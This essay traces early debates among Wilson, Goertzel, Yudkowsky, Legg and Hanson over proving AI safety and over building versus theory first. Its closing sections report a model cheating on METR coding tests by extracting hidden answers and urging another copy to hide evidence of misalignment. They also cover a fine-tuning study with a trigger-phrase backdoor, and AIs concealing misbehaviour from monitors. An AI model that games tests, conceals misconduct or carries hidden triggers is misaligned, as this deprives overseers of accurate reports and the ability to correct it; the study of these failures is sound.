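Michael Wilson thought the argument over complexity theory had stopped being useful, and in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005) he set out in twelve numbered points what he and, to a lesser extent, SIAI were claiming. These points are the clearest account of verification to come out of the exchange. Wilson was replying to Goertzel, who held that emergent behaviour can be predicted from the parts in principle, but only with an impractical amount of computing. Goertzel's claim is much weaker than Loosemore's.

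Wilson wanted a guarantee only that the "optimisation targets" of the whole system, roughly what it is steering towards, would not drift out of a certain region. He did not need to know what the AI would do or think at any moment, and he agreed that predicting much more than the targets would be impossible. He accepted any amount of emergence as long as the targets stayed in that region. He wanted a technical argument that they would, because people who feel sure that something will work but have no such argument are usually wrong.

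In the Game of Life, one can prove a limit that holds for every pattern without listing the patterns or predicting their details. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so influence can spread by at most one cell per step. A dead cell at least 100 cells from the nearest live one must therefore stay dead for the next 99 steps, whatever gliders or guns form elsewhere.

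Wilson, however, needed a limit on something much less concrete than a cell. The targets an AI steers towards depend on what its concepts mean, and Goertzel had argued in 2002 that these meanings can shift as the system learns. If so, predicting only the targets may require predicting much of the thinking that Wilson was willing to leave free.

He thought verification was probably possible for AGI designs with unbounded computing power. The critical question was whether a design could satisfy the same theory and run on a real computer. He was working on this and knew of nobody else who was. SIAI had done little on it, and he wished Yudkowsky would publish more. He was sceptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about what goals a Friendly AI should have but supported the work on keeping those goals stable. SL4 readers had no published result against which to check the claim about unbounded computing power.

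He wrote that the known approaches required a system to be "Bayesian from the ground up". When he first accepted this, a practical design seemed impossible, because the powerful techniques he knew, including improved genetic algorithms and neural networks whose connections change, were difficult or impossible to verify. He had since come to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but he offered this only as a personal opinion.

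Wilson's sixth point comes closest to answering Loosemore. He argued that by restricting how components can interact, designers can ensure that any set of rational components in a rational framework forms a rational whole. Loosemore had said that nobody had ever seen a Complex system like that. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. For example, if no pipe in a chain can let out more water than enters it, neither can the chain. Sound probability judgement doesn't carry over so easily, as in the example of the two modules with one camera, but a framework could record which image each report came from and count the image once.

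Keeping track of such connections takes a lot of computing resources. For 100 yes-or-no facts that may depend on one another in any way, a complete table of probabilities has 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. Designers make the problem manageable by assuming that most of the facts are independent, and a false assumption of independence misled the third module. Wilson wrote that he meant something specific and moderately complicated by "rational" but had no space to describe it fully, so his readers could not tell how he avoided this problem.

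He said it seemed "entirely possible" to build an AGI without his approach, through emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and that he and SIAI would worry much less if it weren't. They thought this route a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. He conceded that if verification proved impossible, people should perhaps go ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, or try to increase human intelligence first, but he thought many researchers dismissed verification early so that they could get on with the "fun stuff".

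### "Proofs are for mathematicians"

The two men argued again on 24 October, this time about the word "proof". Loosemore wrote that "proofs are for mathematicians", and that asking for one about an AGI's behaviour was like asking for proof that no tree could ever naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson (2005), in *Loosemore's Proposal*, answered that this only meant a verifiable AGI would resemble software more than an organism.

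Loosemore's tree comparison suits a system that somebody grows and then examines. Nobody wrote the tree's genome to make a proof possible, and evolution has no specification that excludes smiley faces. An engineer who built a machine to print artificial leaves could easily prove that it prints only green, because the engineer decides what goes into the machine. Wilson's reply therefore depends on whether people can build a mind more the way they build software than the way evolution produces trees, and neither Wilson nor Loosemore had built one.

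Loosemore proposed experiments that would give small cognitive systems different motivational systems and test whether they stayed stable in simple virtual worlds. He had offered this kind of indication in place of a guarantee. Later that day he told Wilson that SIAI had no workable theory, only "armchair speculation". Wilson admitted that he didn't have such a theory and wasn't working on one, but said that such theories come from years of work on precursors, and that he could see SIAI making steady progress on those.

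### What undecidability rules out

Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. People who think verification is hopeless often appeal to these results, but neither rules out proofs about particular programs.

Two short programs show that it is easier to prove that some programs will stop than others. The first starts with a positive whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0. It always stops, because the number falls at each step and cannot fall forever. The second also starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1, and repeats this until it reaches 1, if it ever does. Mathematicians have tried for decades, without success, to prove that it stops for every starting number. A programmer who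 needs a guarantee can stick to programs like the first. Some programming languages allow only such programs, but some useful programs cannot be written in them.

Engineers can also guarantee limits on a system's behaviour without understanding every part of it. If an incomprehensible planner controls a boiler, for example, a ten-line program can check each command and block any that would raise the pressure above a set limit. To prove that the limit holds, engineers need to understand only the program and the physics of the boiler. This works because a gauge can measure pressure. A similar program for Friendliness would have to recognise harm in any plan a superintelligence might propose, so it would need to be very intelligent itself.

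Learning does not put a program beyond proof either. Suppose training has produced a tiny network that takes an input *x* between 0 and 1 and computes

*h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *y* = 3 − *h*.

Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, *h* lies between 0 and 1, and the output *y* must lie between 2 and 3. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it holds even though nobody chose the numbers by hand. Larger networks are harder to check because 300 units that can each be on or off may have as many as 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Calculating bounds layer by layer avoids checking them all, but the bounds may be too loose to be useful. This kind of proof also requires a property that can be stated mathematically, and nobody has a formula for "no one comes to harm".

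Undecidability therefore does not rule out Wilson's programme, but neither does it show that the programme can succeed. Programs are easiest to prove correct when their programmers have kept them simple for that purpose, while a general intelligence has to acquire knowledge that its programmers never had. One can prove that a learning program updates its probabilities correctly and still know very little about the concepts it will learn. In its later technical research agenda, MIRI left program verification to others because it already had plenty of researchers, and concentrated on questions that ordinary AI research might not settle.

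### Legg's argument from power

In 2006 Shane Legg thought he had sketched a proof that nobody could prove an AI Friendly. The blogger Artir, in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016), reports that it "wasn't solid" in the end. As the commenter jsevillamol understood it, the core argument was that proving an AI both powerful and safe would also prove it powerful, and that Gödel's theorem about true but unprovable statements rules this out.

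Legg's doctoral thesis contains a related result that has held up better, about programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. In outline, for any such predictor, a slightly longer program can generate a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the one predicted. To predict all sequences up to a certain complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces each one, a predictor must therefore be about that complex itself.

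Proofs cannot establish complexity beyond some limit. Suppose a modest set of axioms could prove that a particular program cannot be produced by any program shorter than a million bits. A short search program could then go through all possible proofs, find the first one of this kind and print the program it describes. The search program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would have produced something that supposedly needs at least a million. So if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, and beyond some level nobody can use them to prove that a particular predictor is that powerful.

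Artir hoped that a similar proof might exist for Friendliness, but the inference from power to safety is weak. As jsevillamol pointed out, a proof could take the form "*if* this AGI is powerful, then it is safe", without having to establish that the AGI is powerful. The boiler is a simple example, since the limit on pressure holds however well the planner performs. Artir answered that proving things about simple agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma was still far from proving that a full AGI is friendly. He later added a note saying that he had become more optimistic.

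*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents a newer impossibility result that applies to AI systems however they are built, including by training. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and AGI as always matching or exceeding human capability. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. The paper proves this for program verification, planning and graph reachability, the problem of whether a path connects two points in a network.

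A simplified example in the style of Turing shows why. Someone writes a program that queries the system about whether the program will ever stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. If the system answers no or declines to answer, the program stops. Both yes and no would be false, so a safe system has to decline. A person who trusts the system can work this out and so knows that the program stops, but the system can't give that answer without making it false.

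The result is sound but matters less for safety than the paper's title suggests. The difficult question is about the system's own answer, and a program that consulted a human in the same way would defeat the human instead. Failing such a question hardly makes an AI less useful or more dangerous. The paper also uses "safe" to mean truthful, while Wilson wanted to keep an AI's goals within bounds. It acknowledges that real-world deployments can rely on more practical meanings of safety and trust.

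### How sure a proof would make anyone

*Uncontrollability of AI* (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who think advanced AI can be controlled. It argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has published a rigorous argument that people can control advanced AI even in principle. The lack of such an argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. The paper accepts Yudkowsky's point that people should study the problem in great detail before concluding that it is. Loosemore had called asking for guarantees a waste of time, but *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) still challenged researchers to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values while they improve themselves.

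Even a finished proof would leave some doubt. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on LessWrong, says that a proof of Friendliness might be wrong, and that any working AGI would have to differ greatly from the mathematical ideal that the proof covered. Suppose a team is 95% sure that its proof contains no error and 90% sure that its formal definition of Friendliness captures what people want. If these doubts are independent, the team should be no more than about 86% sure of a good outcome based on the proof. Checking every step by computer might bring the first figure close to 100%, but the combined figure would still not exceed 90%.

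In a discussion with another list member, Matt Mahoney, Wilson described a compromise in which designers would prove some constraints on what the AI could do, then use calculation and perhaps experiments to show that it would probably stay Friendly. He thought this hybrid was almost certainly better than relying on emergence. His main worry was that any serious uncertainty would compound each time the AI rewrote itself, until the original estimate was worthless. He preferred a full proof if one was available, with many layers of redundancy "just to be sure".

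## Whether safety theory or a working system should come first

Before anyone ran an AI, Wilson wanted a technical argument that it would stay safe, but in 2005 nobody had one. In the meantime, people who hoped to build AGI could work on the theory and put off building, or build a modest system and study what it did. Yudkowsky had by then chosen to work on the theory, while Goertzel had chosen to build a system.

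### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that until late 2002 he had meant to go ahead at full speed. He then worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done, as far as they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He had no code ready to run, but he refused to take comfort in that because he had fully intended to write it. As recently as June 2002, he had felt tentatively ready to call his design for a Friendly AI structurally inescapable.

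Yudkowsky's earlier plans had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake and given reasons for accepting it. He now thought that only ignorance had let him argue this way. Nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without some idea of how large it is and what happens if things go wrong. A hiker who has never heard of landmines will expect a bad step to twist his ankle, so he will think the short cut is worth the risk. Yudkowsky decided that he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

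He also stopped measuring himself against rivals. Even the most careful team in the world might not be careful enough, because the problem is just as hard when other teams do badly.

Yudkowsky wrote that saying "I'm not ready" hurt his standing with other AGI researchers, who respected people who had code or would write it as soon as they got funding. He said they had no category for someone who intended to build an AGI, knew that he couldn't yet, and was trying to work out what was missing. Goertzel, commenting on the post, replied that this was theoretical AI research, which many academics do. He doubted that big breakthroughs would come from theory alone but was glad that people were pursuing both theoretical and practical work.

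Records from the time fit this story fairly well, although Yudkowsky told it six years later and it is as neat as a conversion story. SIAI cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003. Early that year, Yudkowsky offered Goertzel the wager about AIXI, under which Goertzel would have to admit he was unready if he lost. Yudkowsky had apparently just made the same admission about himself.

His argument is strongest against building a seed AI to see what happens. It is weaker against experiments on small programs that can't improve themselves, since such experiments are one way to discover dangers. His rule specifies what a team must know before it launches a powerful system, but not how the team should learn it.

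### From structure to content

*Creating Friendly AI* was mostly about the structure of a goal system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay that readers first knew as "Collective Volition", was mainly about what goals the AI should have.

Yudkowsky started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is really in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to apply this idea to all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", and then act where those wishes agree.

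An AI's estimate of a person's future wishes might be unreliable. The wishes may be unpredictable, or they may contradict each other, as when he will complain whether or not he gets a banana. They may also be so far from his present views that nobody could explain them to him. If the uncertainty becomes too great, a young Friendly AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky offered this as an initial plan for the world. The AI would first find out what kind of system people would want in its place, and it might then rewrite or replace itself. The programmers could therefore make some mistakes, but their first version had to be precise enough to run and good enough to answer very hard questions. Yudkowsky revised part of the scheme within two days of writing it and warned that he might scrap all of it in 2005.

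Three months earlier, Goertzel (2004) had criticised a similar idea in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He observed that most people believe in God and consider this belief good, so an AI built on what people wish they were might adopt it too, which he thought would be a mistake. One could ask what people would wish if they were wiser, but then someone has to define "wiser". Yudkowsky's "knew more" and "thought faster" are an attempt at a definition, and they probably remove some plain errors of fact, but the programmers still have to judge what counts as a faithful extrapolation.

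Yudkowsky thought that choosing the AI's goals was neither the hardest problem nor the most urgent one. He compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before the revolution. Keeping a precisely specified goal stable through self-modification, which he and Goertzel had argued about in 2002, now seemed to him "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought the hardest part was specifying a goal that would not automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. In his view, a goal based on a reward button or a count of smiles would do so.

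He published on the easier subject partly because he felt obliged to say what he would do if he succeeded. As a result, outsiders could read much about the goals his AI would have but little about how he would build it. They had no good way to judge whether his theoretical work was making progress.

The essay also shows that putting theory first still allowed for tests. Yudkowsky expected programmers to code the first version and tinker with it, perhaps for years. Before setting it irrevocably in motion, they would have to verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. They might also need a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. These checks require a running system, so theory would have to come before the launch but not before all of the code.

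### Learning by building

In Goertzel's essay, "Transcension" means a technological change deep enough to alter the nature of life and mind. He still believed that researchers had to experiment on reasonably intelligent AIs before they could study goal stability. He therefore wanted them to build AIs below human level as quickly and carefully as they could, tell the public what they found, and only then choose how to continue.

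Much of the work would resemble raising a child, with researchers teaching a "baby AI" by example and scolding it when it behaved badly. They would also spend much of their time examining and adjusting its mind. Goertzel hoped such experiments would test his belief that abstract values survive self-modification better than specific rules.

Goertzel proposed that researchers build full AGIs as fast as possible if the results were reassuring. If the results were frightening, they would instead build a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep human life roughly as it is and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. He thought the Steward would be much easier to build than a safe self-improving AI because it would not need to rewrite itself.

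The Steward is a weak fallback. Forbidding self-modification removes one source of goal drift, but the Steward would still have power over everyone and might misunderstand what it was meant to preserve. If experiments with small AIs had frightened their makers, the makers would have little reason to trust a large one. Goertzel also conceded that even good experiments would have limited value, because a Transcension makes earlier expectations obsolete.

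Pei Wang, an AI researcher with his own design for a general reasoning system, extended the comparison with children in a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser. He argued that an intelligent system adapts, so its goals change with experience and depend only partly on the ones it started with. In his view, nobody could make such a system safe by design, just as parents cannot choose to have only babies who will never become criminals. People would have to rely mainly on educating it, though Wang accepted that this could not guarantee safety either.

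But education works on children because of the dispositions they are born with. No upbringing could make a person as self-sacrificing as a worker ant. An AI's makers would have to decide whether it started out like a person, like an ant, or like neither, so Wang's argument still leaves them a good deal of design work. If he was right that goals keep changing, a powerful AI's goals could also change after its education ends, which is a reason to worry.

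Wang thought that safety would improve only through more research on all the related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether, by the same reasoning, people should try to make bird flu deadlier to humans. He also argued that some safety problems, such as representing human values coherently, don't depend on which AGI design succeeds.

### Legg's objection

Legg had written four years earlier, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design "will probably miss some important things". He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on finishing the theory first would probably lose the race.

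Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is not a module to add to an AI. He regarded Friendliness research as AGI research that rules out large parts of the design space as unstable. This partly answers Legg's first point, since the theorists will eventually have a design. But it strengthens his second, because, as Legg replied, one small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

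Some invented numbers show when Legg's advice is good. Suppose a careful team could launch now, with a 90% chance of being first and a 20% chance that its AI turns out well. If it spends ten more years on theory, the chance that its AI turns out well rises to 80%, but its chance of being first falls to 10%. A careless rival's AI has a 5% chance of turning out well. If only the first AI matters, the chances of a good outcome are:

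launch now: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 18.5%

wait: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%

The team should launch now, although launching will probably cause a disaster. But this conclusion depends heavily on the 20% figure, and Yudkowsky argued that an ignorant team can't estimate it. If the true figure is 2%, launching now gives a 2.3% chance of a good outcome, and waiting is much better.

The theory could still be useful even if the careful team lost the race. One commenter suggested that if Yudkowsky finished the theory while somebody else finished an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. If the careful team's work raises the rival's chance from 5% to 30%, waiting gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%. This works only if the theory fits the rival's design and the rival is willing to use it. Legg had reason to doubt both, since he expected theorists without a design to miss important things,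 and most AI researchers he talked to about safety thought the idea was nuts.

### The premises behind each order

Much of the disagreement over whether safety theory or a working system should come first reflects different views on how fast an AI would improve, whether early systems resemble later ones, whether people could undo a mistake, and whether rivals would wait.

| Takeoff | Early systems resemble later ones | People can undo mistakes | Rivals will wait | Order supported |
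|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Build, test and repair |
| Slow | No | Yes | Yes or no | Build in stages, with new tests at each stage |
| Fast | Yes | No | Yes | Study small systems, but launch nothing powerful until the theory is ready |
| Fast | No | No | Yes | Theory first |
| Fast | No | No | No | Neither order is safe |

Goertzel's plan is closest to the first two rows, because he expected any hard takeoff to come late enough to leave time for experiments.

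Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff and did not expect rivals to wait, so his case for theory also depended on the claim that launching an AI without it would almost certainly be fatal. If so, even a small chance of finishing the theory in time is worth more than winning the race without it. Goertzel called this claim the "Scary Idea" and rejected it.

Experiments on early AI systems are useful only if those systems share the later ones' faults and show them while still harmless. Experiments on an AI too weak to seize its reward button could mislead researchers even if a later version runs the same program. A slow takeoff doesn't ensure that early systems will reveal these faults, or that people can undo mistakes. An AI that hides its aims for ten years, while people come to depend on it, could be as hard to correct as one that becomes powerful in a day.

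### Improving the odds without a guarantee

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, tried to avoid choosing between developing theory and building a system. They thought Friendliness probably could not be guaranteed, because a proof would require major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world, for which physicists have no complete theory. They aimed instead to make a Friendly AI significantly more likely than not.

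Three of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals concern the AI itself. It should be able to learn ethics in several ways, including reasoning, imitation and sensing how others feel. Its teaching should match its stage of development, because a machine that hasn't learned to share would understand little of a lecture on justice. It should also have stable top-level goals from which it derives its other goals. This last proposal brought Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky, although the goals in Goertzel and Pitt's OpenCog project would not direct everything the system did.

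Four more of Goertzel and Pitt's proposals concern the AI's surroundings. Its early self-improvement should be fairly slow and involve people. It should have close links to the internet and a wide range of users. People with opposing views should use better online tools to agree on the values it receives. It should also belong to a community of AGIs that could correct a member that went wrong, though Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

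They preferred this kind of human discussion to Yudkowsky's idea of having software extrapolate people's wishes. They saw no strong reason to believe that the extrapolated wishes would converge, and thought that choosing among the many ways to program the extrapolation would take subtle human judgement anyway.

Goertzel and Pitt's last two proposals were to develop AGI software and the theory of its ethics together, and to start soon. They argued that the same ideas would produce results more slowly in 2012 than ten or twenty years later, when computers and programming tools would be better, so starting early would give ethical theory time to keep up.

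In 2004, Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite lesson from the same trend. He wrote that more computing power makes it easier for people to stumble on a self-improving AI they don't understand, but does nothing for Friendliness. The two arguments are compatible, but Goertzel and Pitt's holds only if starting early doesn't also speed up everyone who comes later. An open-source project has trouble meeting that condition because it gives its methods to anyone who wants them. Goertzel and Pitt themselves imagined one team using OpenCog to build an "AGI Nanny", much like the Singularity Steward, while another used a copy of the same code to rush towards a self-improving AI.

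They did not expect governments to stop such a race. Before a spectacular breakthrough, officials could not distinguish dangerous general AI from useful narrow AI clearly enough to ban it. After such a breakthrough, some countries would continue the work for its advantages, and a ban that others ignored might leave the work to less careful people.

Their report on OpenCog also shows that building systems had taught people little about goals by then. The team gave its characters in a virtual world demands for energy, certainty and company, but had not chosen these demands to promote Friendliness. It was still studying how the demands interact, and Goertzel and Pitt wrote that it was unclear how far general principles would emerge. Eight years after Goertzel had looked forward to experiments on goals that survive self-modification, OpenCog was not yet ready for them, and the theorists had not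 finished a theory.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed the institute's strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt and Amodei found failures like the smiley-faces implausible. Karnofsky suggested that it would be best to leave many of the hardest safety problems until more advanced AI tools could help people solve them. Yudkowsky replied that there might be too little time by then, and that it was not clear anyone could build AIs that were both that helpful and safe.

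Karnofsky's suggestion requires a period when AIs are good enough to help with the theory but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. The period must also be long enough for researchers to check the tools' work and use it to build safer successors, which they could do in ten years but not in a few hours.

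## How the early claims fared as AI took a different form

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a second debate they held in 2011. The two men disagreed about what intelligence mostly consists of, and events have since tested some of their claims.

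Neither man described the kind of AI that developers later built. A neural network consists of simple connected units with numerical settings, billions of them in a large system. A training program adjusts these settings little by little to improve the outputs. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, released in 2023.

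### Architecture or knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Cyc, a project begun by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose staff entered facts about the world by hand in a logical notation. Lenat had concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. If it was right, no clever new architecture would let one project leap ahead of the others. In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got thousands of details right and which nobody could redesign from a single deep theory.

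Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as before, while Cyc would keep only a little mathematics. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin anyone's ability to hold a conversation. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that "Intelligence is mostly about architecture". He used "architecture" to mean things like knowing to look for causes, and wrote that it comes mostly from deep insights.

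Language models fit neither Hanson's view nor Yudkowsky's well. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. But their abilities came from fairly simple architectures, a vast amount of content and a great deal of computing power, and Yudkowsky had expected computing power to matter much less than algorithms.

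*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, scores the two men prediction by prediction, asking in each case whose view would have left a believer more surprised. Yudkowsky wins on Cyc, and also, by a small margin, on AI arriving before computer emulations of scanned human brains. Hanson wins on three points that bear on whether one project could race ahead:

- Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they had learned. Developers now routinely adapt one network's learning to another task, and can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their settings.
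- He expected improvements to one AI to be of little use to others. Most of the field has settled on a single architecture, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text alike.
- He expected algorithms to dominate. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, which over eight years is sixteen doublings, or a 65,000-fold increase.

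The review, one reader's judgement of a 700-page book, gives Hanson a slightly better record overall and says that other weightings would make it a draw or a clear win for him. The result on computing power doesn't refute Yudkowsky's estimate that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, because the estimate was about the best possible design, not the designs people actually found. It was still a poor guide to what would happen.

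In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than what he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than the part of his view he was sure of. He separated the claim that an AI which gets far enough will climb to superintelligence from the claim that abilities may rise a long way before then simply because developers use more computing power. The claim about computing power has proved correct, but this is little evidence of what an AI that could redesign itself would do. Hanson could also fairly say that growth spread over many years and companies is closer to what he had described.

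### Claims that depended on a design

Many early claims were about a particular kind of machine, so researchers can use neural networks to test them only where neural networks resemble that kind of machine in the relevant respect.

| Early claim | What it assumed | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Every subgoal should get its value from a single supergoal | A goal system that programmers write and can inspect | Very little, because developers do not write a supergoal into a language model |
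| An AI with Friendliness at the top would reorganise itself into a dual network | A mind that rewires its own concepts | Almost none, because a training program adjusts the settings |
| AIXI-tl cannot predict a copy of itself | An agent that runs every short program in each cycle | None, because neural networks don't choose actions this way |
| A well-designed mind needs little data | An architecture based on deep insight | Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, but nobody claims they have such an architecture |
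| Neural networks are difficult or impossible to verify | A builder who wants proof that goals will stay within bounds | Supports the claim: companies released large networks without any such proof |

Michael Wilson made the claim about verification in 2005, as a reason to build AGI out of something other than neural networks. In a comment on Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Yudkowsky called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", meaning success at making an AI pursue what people want, because deep learning is so opaque. Another commenter objected that developers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. A third answered that having the numbers is different from understanding how they produce an answer. The third commenter is right about the kind of guarantee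 Wilson wanted, though full access does make experiments much easier on a network than on a person.

Bill Hibbard's proposal came closest of the early ones to what developers did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model does the job that Hibbard gave to software trained to recognise happiness.

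Yudkowsky's smiling mannequins could fool a simple component that the builders had fixed early on. Unlike Hibbard's recogniser, a reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, so, as the commenter Stephen McAleese pointed out, it should contain all of the language model's knowledge. Hibbard was therefore right to argue against Yudkowsky that the part of the system that judges people's reactions could be highly intelligent too. But a reward model is trained to predict ratings, and people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are wrong or that only look good.

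### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

The general argument that a capable system will exploit the gap between what its makers measure and what they want doesn't depend on any of these designs. Some of the best evidence for it emerged when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

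METR counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task did not allow. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

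| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the five cheating attempts, the rate is 40%, but it rests on only five tasks. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

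Yudkowsky, Hutter and others had predicted this kind of behaviour by reasoning about agents quite unlike a language model, so its appearance here gives their arguments some support, though it is limited. METR thinks the amount of cheating also depends on its prompts and on the exact wording of the tasks. The number of cheating attempts also doesn't show what caused them. A system that plans to get the highest possible score would cheat, but so would one that had learned the habit in training because shortcuts were often rewarded. Only the planner is much like an AIXI agent that waits for a chance to control its own reward button.

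METR focused on the model's capabilities rather than its goals, but it noted some overt bad tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found these reports fairly reassuring about OpenAI's monitoring, because developers who catch such open misconduct would probably catch something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

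Yudkowsky had described almost the same problem in 2021. He imagined an AI that plots openly until it realizes its operators are watching. The visible plots then disappear, and the operators credit their latest training method.

Evidence can count against this theory, even though both misbehaviour and good behaviour seem to confirm it, if the developers have another way to check the model. Suppose the incidents stop after a round of training, and that this was equally likely whether the training repaired the model or taught it to hide its misbehaviour. The developers then can't learn which happened from the lack of incidents alone. But suppose they can also read the text the model writes while reasoning towards an answer, and that this would expose two in three models that hide misbehaviour. Finding no sign of misbehaviour is then three times as likely with a repaired model as with one that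 hides it. METR accordingly praised OpenAI for not training the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, which would have spoiled this check. It also said that outsiders who test a model just before release cannot determine whether it is hiding misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that testing could not guarantee that an AI had acquired the right values. METR's experience supports him, although testing did reveal the cheating. The report calls for some caution because OpenAI had to approve it before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

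### A narrow lesson with broad effects

None of the general arguments, AIXI or the early designs predicted a result that Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. The examples contained nothing about morality or AI.

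The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight chosen questions, about a fifth of its answers were what they called misaligned. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave people dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving someone.

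In another version, the insecure code appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so anyone testing it without the phrase would have thought it safe. The size of the effect varied widely between models. Because the researchers had selected the eight questions, the rate of one misaligned answer in five can't be taken as the rate for such a model in general.

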